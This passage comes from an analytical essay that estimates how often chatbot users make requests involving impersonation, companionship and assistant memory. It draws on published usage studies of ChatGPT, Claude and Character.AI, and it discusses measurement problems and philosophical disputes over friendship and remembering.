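The largest count of chats with imitations of real people comes from Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters and talk to each other's creations. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected 2.1 million English greetings, which are the characters' opening messages. They used software to find names in the greetings and linked about a quarter of the characters to a "fandom", such as Harry Potter or a particular band.

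Characters linked to a fandom had 22.3 billion chats. Members of K-pop bands accounted for 6.6% of these, celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for 2.4% and athletes for 1.1%. In total, imitations of real people accounted for about 10%, or 2.2 billion chats.

The percentage leaves out chats with characters outside a fandom, such as "Psychologist" and "Billionaire CEO", both among the ten most popular characters in the data. None of those ten is a real person. The software also misses many characters that belong to a fandom. When annotators read a sample of characters for which it had found no fandom names, they linked half of them to one. People go to Character.AI to talk to characters, so even with an exact figure, we would learn little about an assistant that people mostly use for emails and advice.

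One count covers ChatGPT itself, but it is small and old. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2024), in *Interrogating AI*, read a random sample of 372 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all written by 9 January 2023. In 11 of them (3.0%), the user had asked ChatGPT to imitate a real person. With so few posts, the 95% interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%.

These are shares of forum posts, and people post what they find funny or surprising. Only 17 of the 372 posts (4.6%) were about help with writing, whereas Writing averaged 28% of messages in the later ChatGPT study. If the forum underrepresents ordinary writing this much, it probably overrepresents celebrity impressions.

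Fraud is also partly missing from the data that Anthropic shared with the Stanford team. The data excluded conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies, but fraudsters' requests that looked like ordinary business letters would have remained.

### A coding exercise that would give a figure

These counts do not support even a rough range for the contact share of impersonation. Researchers could get one from WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat also records users' approximate location and a scrambled version of their IP address, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M has less information of this kind. The 100,000 WildChat messages that Chatterji and colleagues have already labelled would be a convenient place to start:

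1. Put a message in the "likely" group if its label is personal writing, fiction, role play, image creation or other media, or if the conversation contains a phrase such as "act as", "reply as" or "for my boss to send".
2. Draw 1,000 messages from this group and 1,000 from the rest, and have three coders read each one with the whole conversation before it.
3. Ask whether the user wants the words, voice or likeness of a real person, who that person is, whether he or she seems to have agreed, and who will receive the result.
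4. Record imitations of style separately, so that readers can include or exclude them.
5. Weight the two groups by size, as in any two-stage sample, and repeat the calculation with each IP address counted once.

Searching for names would not be enough for the first step, because it would pick up requests for facts, such as "Tell me about Marie Curie", and miss phrases such as "my late father". The last step prevents one user with 400 requests for celebrity portraits from determining the result. At two minutes per message, the coding would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person.

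The result would describe chatbot use up to May 2024, so it would be weak evidence about agents that send messages. Researchers studying those agents would first have to decide what to count. A user who tells an agent to answer everything in her inbox has made one request, but fifty people may receive a reply in her name.

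## Companionship: the assistant as friend, partner or counsellor

Companionship is the concept with the best data, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched their users' conversations for emotional use. But most of their figures cover more than companionship. The same percentage may include a user who asks how to make up with her sister and another who says good night to the assistant every evening, although only the second raises the question of whether the assistant is a friend.

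### Anthropic's study of Claude

According to Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were affective, meaning personal exchanges that users sought out of emotional or psychological need. The study started with about 4.5 million conversations from adults' free and Pro accounts, and 131,484 remained after filtering. Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

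Romantic or sexual role play made up less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it, so this figure reflects how Claude responds as well as what users want.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) counts a conversation as companionship if the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection from the assistant or a character it plays. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each transcript and could assign it more than one category.

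Two filters lower the count. Anthropic first removed conversations that were mainly for producing content, because pilot studies had found many requests such as advertisements for coaching businesses. Removing advertisements seems right, but the filter would probably also remove the conversations of a lonely man who has Claude write a story every night about the two of them on holiday. Anthropic also removed role play with fewer than four messages from the user, so a user who only exchanges a quick good night with an invented boyfriend might not count. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations each filter removed.

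The six affective categories also leave out some emotionally significant conversations. In a separate sample of 116,015 conversations that were not content creation, 86% of those that Claude judged emotionally significant fell into at least one category. The rest often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic deliberately excluded as requests for information.

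Other errors raise the count. Anthropic found a companionship cluster called "navigate romantic relationship challenges" that may have been interpersonal advice. The counselling category included people drafting clinical documents, although it was supposed to exclude paperwork about counselling.

To check Claude's labels, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for example by sending feedback. Claude agreed with them 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation and 84.3% of the time on its affective type. These rates don't measure how well Claude recognises companionship, because a random 100 conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one case of companionship or role play. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other conversations, those errors could account for the whole published figure.

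### Advice about a friend

When a user asks whether to lend money to an old friend, every concept in the request applies without difficulty. The border rules exclude this request from the contact share for companionship, along with most of the conversations counted in the 2.9%.

Advice and companionship are hard to separate. Anthropic found that in every affective category except sexual role play, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice. This makes sense, because people who want company talk about the other people in their lives. To tell the two apart, a coder could ask whether a good article on the subject would have satisfied the user. An article might well satisfy someone wondering about a loan, but not someone who wants to tell somebody about her day.

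Chatterji and colleagues don't make this distinction in their ChatGPT study. They put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. At June 2025's volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, these shares would come to roughly 50 million and 10 million messages. The 1.9% includes the question about the loan. Both shares leave out small talk and any messages the classifier failed to recognise as Self-Expression.

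In a separate classification, Chatterji and colleagues found that in 11% of messages, users expressed views or feelings without wanting information or action. This would include a woman telling ChatGPT that her sister rang today, but also a man complaining about a referee. The 11% is therefore no better as an estimate of companionship, though it shows how much conversation the topic labels could miss.

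The contact share of companionship is probably below 0.5% of conversations for Claude. For ChatGPT, it would be a little over 2% of messages if every message in the two categories counted, but it is likely well below that unless a lot of small talk is companionship.

### Why online posts put companionship first

In 2025, the consultant Marc Zao-Sanders ranked "therapy and companionship" first among the things people use generative AI for. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with their own figure of 1.9% and suggest that his sample was unrepresentative because he collected it by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles.

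Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, replies that the gap is smaller than it looks. Therapy and companionship made up only about 4% of his data. His list has well over 100 uses, so the average share is below 1%, and a use with 4% can easily come first. The order also depends on how finely a list divides other uses. If OpenAI had counted the editing of emails, essays, CVs and reports separately, relationships would have moved up its ranking with no change in how people used ChatGPT.

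The 4% and the 1.9% measure different things, however. Usage logs record what people do on one platform, surveys record what they say when asked, and online posts record what they choose to tell others. Someone who thinks a chatbot got her through a divorce has more reason to post about it than someone who used one to fix a spreadsheet. Zao-Sanders sees this as a strength, since posts show what people feel strongly about and anonymity lets them be frank. Posts are therefore a good source on what people dispute about companionship, but a poor measure of how often they seek it.

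The 2026 edition has the same limitation. According to Puck, a news outlet, the edition drew more than 12,000 uses from a year of social media posts and again ranked therapy and companionship first, ahead of general troubleshooting. The category still combines therapy with companionship, which need to be separated here because a person can want help with panic attacks without wanting a friend.

### A few users account for much of it

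Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied individual users as well as conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and held a randomised trial. Each classifier checked for one thing, such as the user expressing affection for the chatbot, the assistant using a pet name, or the two discussing being boyfriend and girlfriend.

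The analysis focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth of users triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

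These results describe people who were already heavy users, so the top tenth is about 600 people, not a tenth of everyone on ChatGPT. But they affect how to interpret a share of conversations. If all users have the same number of conversations, a companionship share of 0.5% could mean that everyone seeks company once in 200 conversations, or that 1% of users seek it in half of theirs. An assistant would receive the same number of disputed requests either way, but in the second case they would come repeatedly from the same people.

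Anthropic's data can't distinguish these cases. Its sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category, which Anthropic takes as a sign that a few heavy users did not drive the results. But sampling only a small share of conversations could also produce an average that low. The sample covered 13 days. If Anthropic had picked one conversation in 50 (an invented rate) from people who all talked to Claude once every evening, those who appeared in the sample would average about 1.13 conversations each. Most people would not appear at all, and those who did would nearly always appear only once.

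In the survey, only a minority agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", and heavy users were slightly more likely to agree than a random sample of voice users. Among roughly 400 heavy users whose answers could be compared with their conversations, those who agreed tended to show more affection and seek more support. People chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not be typical.

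This is the closest any of the studies comes to asking whether a contested concept applies. But each person judged a different relationship. A user who confides in ChatGPT every night and one who uses it for recipes can give opposite answers without disagreeing about what a friend is.

Anthropic studied only text, so the figures may also differ for voice. In an earlier sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But in the trial, where participants could not choose between voice and text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led users to show more emotion. The gap in the earlier sample may exist because people who want an emotional conversation prefer to speak.

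### What the trial found about attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

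People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so the trial can't show that longer use caused any of this. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the differences in how much participants' socialising changed.

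On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it. Attachment may draw people away from others, or people with less company may be more inclined to see a chatbot as a friend.

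Among people in the trial who used the chatbot for longer each day, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics the users chose themselves. If the same holds outside the trial, some users may grow attached to an assistant while discussing history or household budgets. A study that counts conversations by topic would miss these users if it looked only at conversations labelled as being about relationships.

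### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a narrower group: people whose emotional attachment to ChatGPT came at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of this heightened attachment.

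Zao-Sanders puts ChatGPT's use in late 2025 at about 800 million people and 20 billion messages a week, an average of 25 messages per person. On those numbers, OpenAI's shares of users and messages with signs of attachment would mean about 1.2 million people and 6 million messages a week, or five messages per person. Even people with signs of attachment may express it in only a few messages, so a sample of single messages is likely to miss them.

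OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably and that it accepts some false positives to find enough real cases. The estimate also excludes people who enjoy the assistant's company and still see their friends, although their relationship with it is just as open to dispute.

The published shares use different units, so they can't be added together:

| Source | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
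| Anthropic | All affective use | 2.9% of Claude conversations |
| Anthropic | Companionship and role play | Under 0.5% of Claude conversations |
| Anthropic | Romantic or sexual role play | Under 0.1% of Claude conversations |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of ChatGPT messages |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Games and role play | 0.4% of ChatGPT messages |
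| Zao-Sanders | Therapy and companionship | About 4% of uses described online |
| OpenAI | Signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% of ChatGPT messages, 0.15% of weekly users |

None of these figures covers companion apps, and the Claude and ChatGPT topic studies also leave out minors.

### When counselling turns into company

Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, but it gives no rate for this. For example, a man might ask how to sleep better after a break-up and, forty messages later, tell Claude about a film because he has nobody else to tell.

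A label based on his opening request would be "counselling" or "health" and wouldn't reflect the change. Clio's usual summary might not reflect it either. The ChatGPT study sampled one message per conversation, so if the last 20 of his 60 messages were companionship, the chance of picking one of them would be one in three. Even then, the classifier might be given only a remark about a film.

Anthropic's labels for affective conversations suit this better, because the model read the whole transcript and could label it as both counselling and companionship. But each conversation still counts only once, however much of it was companionship.

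Checking every message for signs of companionship has the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. If one flag is enough to label the whole conversation, it will mislabel about 40% of conversations with 50 messages (1 − 0.99^50). Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this on the trial data. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, it calculates the chance that a random selection of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

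score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flag in 50 messages and K set to 10, the conversation scores 0.2 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but those users still showed the most signs of emotion. It would also lower the score of a conversation that really did turn into companionship near the end, so it can't replace reading the transcript.

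Some changes in a user's relationship with an assistant happen too slowly to appear in any one conversation. For example, a user might first ask for advice in March and be saying good night every evening by June. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in its safety work on self-harm and harm to others, where signs of risk can be subtle and emerge only over many messages.

### Friendship without need or risk

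Aristotle thought that friends wish each other well for the other's sake, and that both of them know it. He said nobody can be friends with wine, because wine can't return the feeling, and a person who wishes it well only wants it to keep so that he can drink it. People who deny that a chatbot can be a friend often make a similar argument. They say the chatbot produces kind words but doesn't want anything for the user, and there may be nothing the user could want for it.

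Part of this argument is about need. Being useful to friends, by driving them to the hospital or helping them move a sofa, is part of what makes friendship valuable, and a chatbot never needs that kind of help. Defenders of friendship with AI can answer that some human friends hardly need anything either, and that people stay friends with someone who is dying and can give little back. Their opponents will say that a dying friend, unlike a chatbot, can still be hurt if nobody visits.

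Friendship also involves risk. When a woman tells a friend a secret, he could betray her, and if he confides in return, he takes the same risk. He could also lose patience and leave, which is why it means something that he stays. Anthropic observes that Claude doesn't get tired or have bad days. To some people, this shows that its patience takes no effort and so isn't the patience of a friend. Someone whose friends have gossiped about her might value the assistant for this difference. She still takes a risk, because a company holds what she wrote and may change how the assistant behaves.

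Some of these arguments are about facts. Two people may disagree about whether a chatbot is a friend only because one of them thinks it has feelings. A researcher could test this by asking both to assume that it feels nothing. If one still says it is a friend, because it listens and she looks forward to talking to it, and the other still says it isn't, they disagree about the concept. Many people would probably still disagree, as they do about whether a robot that acts like a lover really loves.

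An assistant acting as a romantic partner raises the same questions, and also one about exclusivity, because the same model may be telling thousands of other people that it loves them at the same time. In ordinary role play there is no dispute, because the user knows that the character is invented. A dispute arises only if she comes to think of the relationship as real.

Counselling is different, because nobody expects a human counsellor to need the client's care or confide in the client. People who object to calling an assistant a counsellor usually point out that it has no training or licence and that nobody answers for its mistakes. They would say the same about an untrained neighbour who gave identical advice, so by the human-helper test this dispute is mostly inherited.

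The breakdown share of companionship therefore comes mainly from friends and partners, so it is small, but it may well be a large part of the contact share. Most requests for help with writing raise no serious dispute about authorship, whereas a panel of coders would disagree about almost any user who treats an assistant as a friend.

### What the assistant has to decide

An assistant can often respond well without taking a side. OpenAI gives an example in which a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user, says it wants to add to what other people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. Someone who considers ChatGPT a product could accept this answer, and so could someone who considers it a friend, since good friends want each other to have other friends.

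Disagreeing with the user is a harder case because people's view of the relationship changes what they want the assistant to say. Someone who thinks a friend should be candid will want the assistant to tell a user that she was unfair to her sister, while someone who sees the assistant as a source of comfort may think it shouldn't. Anthropic found that Claude refused or challenged something in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, and raised the concern that people might get used to "endless empathy". Users' language also became slightly more positive by the end of these conversations, though that may only mean people describe their problem first and calm down later.

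Specialists disagree about such replies too. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations, including some about emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. But they may have disagreed about treatment rather than friendship.

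## Memory: what an assistant remembers, forgets and stores for a person

The language model that writes an assistant's replies keeps nothing between messages. Each time a user writes, the product gives the model the text of the conversation so far, called the context, and the model reads it from the beginning. A user who talks to an assistant every evening expects it to know what she said the evening before, but anything it appears to remember about her has to be in that text.

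To carry something over to a new conversation, the product has to store it and add it to the new context. It can do this in several ways:

- Saved notes are short statements, such as "User is vegetarian", that the assistant writes during a chat.
- Retrieval is a search of past chats for passages that bear on the current message.
- A profile is a longer summary that a background process writes from many chats and keeps up to date.

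### How memory changed from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT began with saved notes and added the other methods later. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which the company updated until June 2025, and *Dreaming*, which announced the current system. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* gives the date of that announcement.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
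|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Test of saved memories with a small group of users |
| April 2024 | Launch of saved memories |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories for Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 10 April 2025 | Use of all past chats, at first for paying users |
| 3 June 2025 | A lighter version for free users, based on recent chats |
| 4 June 2026 | A new background profile, with a summary that users can read and correct |

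OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming". Saved memories tended to go out of date, but dreaming can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In OpenAI's own tests, the new system scored 82.8% on factual recall, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

Claude's memory developed in a similar way. In August 2025, Business Today reported that Claude could search past chats on request without storing a profile (*Anthropic adds chat history recall to Claude*). Anthropic introduced a memory summary for Team and Enterprise plans (Anthropic, *Bringing memory to teams at work*). In 2026 it moved most users to a version that saves notes by topic during the chat (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

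### What deletion removes

An assistant can store the same remark in a note, a profile and the original chat, so deleting one copy often leaves the others. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's page on Claude.

| What the user does | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | The chat | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat where she mentioned the fact |
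| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | Nothing | The chat, file or email that contains the fact |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT | What ChatGPT derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Deletes a Claude chat | The chat | The memory entries that Claude made from it |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it and every other copy, such as one in a file or an email in a connected account. In Claude's older version, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the memory summary. This is no longer the case, so a user who learned the old rule would wrongly think that Claude forgets a chat when she deletes it.

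### "As I told you last week"

Whether the assistant has retrieved a remark the user made last week is usually a factual question. The user may have made it in a temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory, or the search may have missed it. But even when the assistant finds the remark, people can disagree about whether that counts as remembering.

We say a doctor remembers a patient's knee injury if he recalls it, but not if he has to read about it in the file just before the appointment. We can make this distinction because people can recall things without a file. An assistant always works from text that the product has put in its context, so some people will say that it only looks things up. Others will say that this is how an assistant remembers, since the user told it about her knee and the information comes back when it is relevant. Both sides would agree about the doctors, so AI causes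 this breakdown in the concept of remembering.

When a person asks an assistant about something she said in an earlier chat, the question of what counts as remembering hardly affects the reply. The assistant can repeat what she said and name the chat it came from, and if it finds nothing, it should say so rather than guess. It would need a view on remembering only if she asked whether it really remembers her.

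### "Forget what I said about my brother"

People can't erase a memory on request. When someone tells a friend to forget what she said about her brother, she wants him not to bring it up, and he can do that while still remembering it. A secretary could tear up her notes, but everyone would know she still remembered. Software can erase text, so a person who asks an assistant to forget something may want it deleted or may only want it not mentioned.

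OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction about how ChatGPT should respond. To follow it, ChatGPT presumably has to keep at least a note of what to avoid. If a user gave a similar instruction about her brother's illness because she wanted every trace of it deleted, ChatGPT would then be storing an additional note about it.

Users want different things from an assistant's memory. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to block certain memories for a while and reactivate them later, while another said it was important to keep them all. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, treats attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far users expect memory to extend. A search for the word "forget" would miss these attempts. Users also use the word to complain, as in *From Momentary Emotion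 Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), where a user reported that a companion understood a correction at once but "later it would forget again".

Much of this is ambiguity, which the assistant could clear up by asking whether the user wants it to stop mentioning something or to delete it. If she chooses deletion, people can still disagree about whether deleting the note but keeping the chat counts as forgetting.

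### "What do you know about me?"

ChatGPT's memory summary shows some of what it knows about a user, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave details out. ChatGPT may also draw on past chats, files and connected email. It is unclear whether it "knows" a fact that it would find only by searching, or a user's gender if it could work it out from her other messages, as Zaman and Garimella's model often did. We would separate what a friend knows from what he could look up or guess, but an assistant has no clear line between them.

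The stored notes can also go beyond what the user said. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had assistants write notes after a chat on an everyday subject, such as organising a garage, in which the user made one passing remark. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with 0–5% when the chat lacked the remark. An assistant that later tells the user she is anxious about numbers presents an impression as a memory. Friends do that too, so this part of the dispute is inherited from disputes about human memory.

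*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) uses the word "dossier", which suggests a file somebody keeps on a person and sounds less friendly than "memory". An assistant can avoid choosing between the two words by listing what it has stored and explaining where else it could look. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, whichever word is used and whether or not an assistant "knows" the data.

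### "Keep track of this so I don't have to"

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to keep a list of the books she has lent to friends, and then stops trying to remember them. Some philosophers would say the list has become part of her memory.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's beliefs can include information stored outside their head. They compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he looked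 it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him. They consider it arbitrary to deny this only because the information is outside his head.

Clark and Chalmers don't claim this for everything a person can look up. Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, finds the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it, though they were less sure that this feature is necessary. The list of books could have all four features. Users rarely ask ChatGPT to save the notes it keeps, so most of those notes would lack the fourth, and a user who knows how often recall fails has reason not to trust it automatically.

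Robert Rupert objected in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) that a notebook doesn't work like human memory. People remember a pair of words better if they thought of a link between the words themselves, and pairs they learned earlier can interfere with new ones. A notebook shows neither effect. Defenders of Clark and Chalmers can answer that Otto's notebook guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her, whether or not it shows these effects. An assistant that revises its notes over time is a little more like human memory than a notebook is, but the revised notes may no longer contain what the user accepted.

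This dispute is inherited, because it began with a notebook and would be much the same if the woman's husband kept the list. It doesn't change the reply either, since the assistant should still record the loans correctly and tell her if the list won't be kept after the conversation. The argument may matter more to the company, because Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with something a person relies on in this way could be as serious as interfering with the person. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" called the change to the new system "really disruptive".

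### Why older logs cannot supply a count

Chatterji and colleagues have no category for memory. They might count "What do you know about me?" as "asking about the model", but they probably wouldn't count a request to keep a list of lent books that way.

Public logs from before memory features existed can't fill the gap. WildChat's visitors also used a separate website instead of ChatGPT itself, so the chatbot had no saved notes about them. If someone wrote "remember this", the chatbot could do so only for the rest of the conversation. Visitors had little reason to ask it to forget a brother's illness, because nothing would carry over to the next conversation.

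### What donated histories show

Recent histories from ChatGPT users can contain such requests. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people's histories from a collection of 300 that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes. ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", and the exported histories recorded each use. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation messages and traced each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

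They then searched those user messages for expressions such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget". ChatGPT had saved only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) after a message with such a command, and these came from 25 users.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got nearly the same result from a much larger set of 179,057 conversations and 1,086,489 prompts, up to February 2026. This is apparently the set Zaman and Garimella used. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the 1,057 users. They searched for commands in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found that a command came before 4.64% of the entries.

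Such searches can wrongly flag "I work in a store" and miss "From now on, call me Sam". But even if users' commands were ten times as common as the searches suggest, they would account for less than half of the entries.

Zaman and Hoque also report personal health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries, which would suggest that ChatGPT stores it disproportionately. The 41% figure is doubtful because their risk scores put 82% of the entries at the lowest level, which they define as containing no personal health data.

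The 4.64% amounts to about 327 entries, or 0.03% of all prompts. This underestimates the contact share for memory because it leaves out questions about what ChatGPT knows, references to earlier conversations and commands that produced no entry. Some of the prompts also date from before ChatGPT had a memory. *RealCompanion* (2026), which covers ten people's long relationships with an AI companion, found that 3.4% of sampled messages depended on something outside the current thread, typically more than 2,000 messages back. People probably refer to the past less often with a general assistant, so the contact share may well lie between 0.03% and 3.4%.

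Researchers may find it hard to repeat the ChatGPT studies. Zaman and Hoque believe ChatGPT's exports no longer contain memory entries, although Anthropic includes them in Claude's. The survey for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) invited users to copy their list of memories from the settings page, but the list doesn't show who asked for each entry. *MemUse* (2026) released 1,872 sessions from 40 users under seven memory conditions. Other researchers could code these for requests about memory, but the participants knew their conversations would become public and chose what to disclose accordingly.

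### Whether users expected the entries

Both teams see a gap between their figures and OpenAI's description of memory as something users control. One OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. But OpenAI already said in its first announcement, in February 2024, that ChatGPT could pick up details itself.

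A user may also expect an assistant to have saved something she never asked it to save. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between ChatGPT conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. A user who knows about the feature may still not know about a particular entry. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice did not appear every time it saved something.

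### Counting requests, entries or answers

If a user mentions once that she is vegetarian and then asks for 200 recipes, at most one of her requests would be counted as being about memory, although the stored note may shape all 200 answers. The recipes still aren't contested, because nobody would dispute what the assistant did.

Memory can also affect answers where it isn't relevant. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this cross-domain leakage, as when a note about someone's health influences an answer about money. In *Before Bringing It Up*, a companion abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role play to soothe a fear of thunder it remembered the user having. One cause may be indiscriminate retrieval, since the memory systems in *OP-Bench* (2026) retrieved many entries even for unrelated questions. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026)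 grouped the notes by area of life before giving them to the model. Their best method reduced leakage by an average of 8.8% across seven models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget her brother's illness. Months later she asks for holiday ideas, and it suggests only places near a hospital, without mentioning him. People could disagree about whether it has forgotten, depending on whether they think forgetting means only not mentioning the illness or also not using the information. Because her request was about travel, a coder would not classify it under memory, and the dispute would not be counted.

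Counting stored entries would instead overcount, because many entries may change nothing. *Remembered as Brief* compared how often answers left out important information after a chat with the passing remark and after the same chat without it. All five models had stored the remark, but it clearly raised the rate of omissions only for DeepSeek's model, by 8 percentage points.

The three shares describe what users ask for, so requests remain the right unit for them. For memory, a company should also run the same messages with and without the stored notes and report how many answers change. An easier but rougher method is to count the answers for which ChatGPT lists a past chat or saved memory under "Sources", although OpenAI cautions that this list may not show everything that shaped a response.

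## The four cases compared, and the arguments over what their frequency shows

The evidence on the four concepts comes from different products and years and is measured in different units. The table puts it side by side and leaves a cell blank where nothing is known.

| Concept | Contact share | Source | Evidence on the breakdown share | Evidence on the consequence share | Quality of measurement |
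|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 17–24% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 | Estimate from Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | Experiments in which people treated AI text much like a ghostwriter's | | Large sample, but no separate accuracy figure for each kind of writing |
| Impersonation | | | | | Only small or unrepresentative counts |
| Companionship | Under 0.5% of Claude conversations; up to 2.4% of ChatGPT messages, without small talk | Anthropic, 2025; Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | A survey in which a minority of users called ChatGPT a friend | Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on which sensitive replies were desirable | Large samples, but few hand-checked cases |
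| Memory | Perhaps 0.03–3.4% of messages | Zaman and Hoque, 2026; *RealCompanion*, 2026 | | | Keyword searches, and a study of ten companion users |

Most of the blanks are in the columns for the breakdown and consequence shares, and the few entries there are indirect.

The contact shares don't show which concept causes the most disputes. Suppose authorship makes up 20% of all requests and companionship 0.4%, and AI makes people disagree about 1% of the authorship requests and 50% of the companionship requests. Each concept then adds 0.2 percentage points to the breakdown share. If the rate for authorship were 5%, it would add 1 point. The dispute rate within authorship is therefore probably the most useful missing number. If it is around 1%, coders could estimate it to within about 0.6 points by reading 1,000 authorship requests.

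### Adding shares that overlap

Adding the contact shares would count some requests twice. For example, a request for a letter "in the style I told you I like" involves both authorship and memory.

Even without knowing the overlaps, we can give limits for the total. If every request in the smaller categories also falls in the largest one, the total equals the largest share. If no request falls in two categories, the total is the sum:

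largest share ≤ share under at least one concept ≤ sum of the shares

The lower limit is 17%, the low estimate for authorship. The high estimates for authorship, companionship and memory add up to about 30% (24 + 2.4 + 3.4).

We have no separate figure for impersonation, but we can estimate the most it could add. The 24% already includes most letters written for someone else to sign, because the classifier labels them Writing, and the 2.4% includes role play. The rest is mainly pictures and recordings of real people. Chatterji and colleagues put Multimedia at just over 7% of messages in mid-2025, so even if all of those involved a real person, the total would be about 37%.

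The true figure is probably much closer to 17% than to 37%. Most pictures show no real person, and the 3.4% for memory comes from people with long relationships with an AI companion.

The limits also mix messages with conversations. Suppose companionship makes up 0.5% of conversations, and these average 20 messages while others average five. Companionship would then make up 2% of messages.

### How many users a rare request reaches

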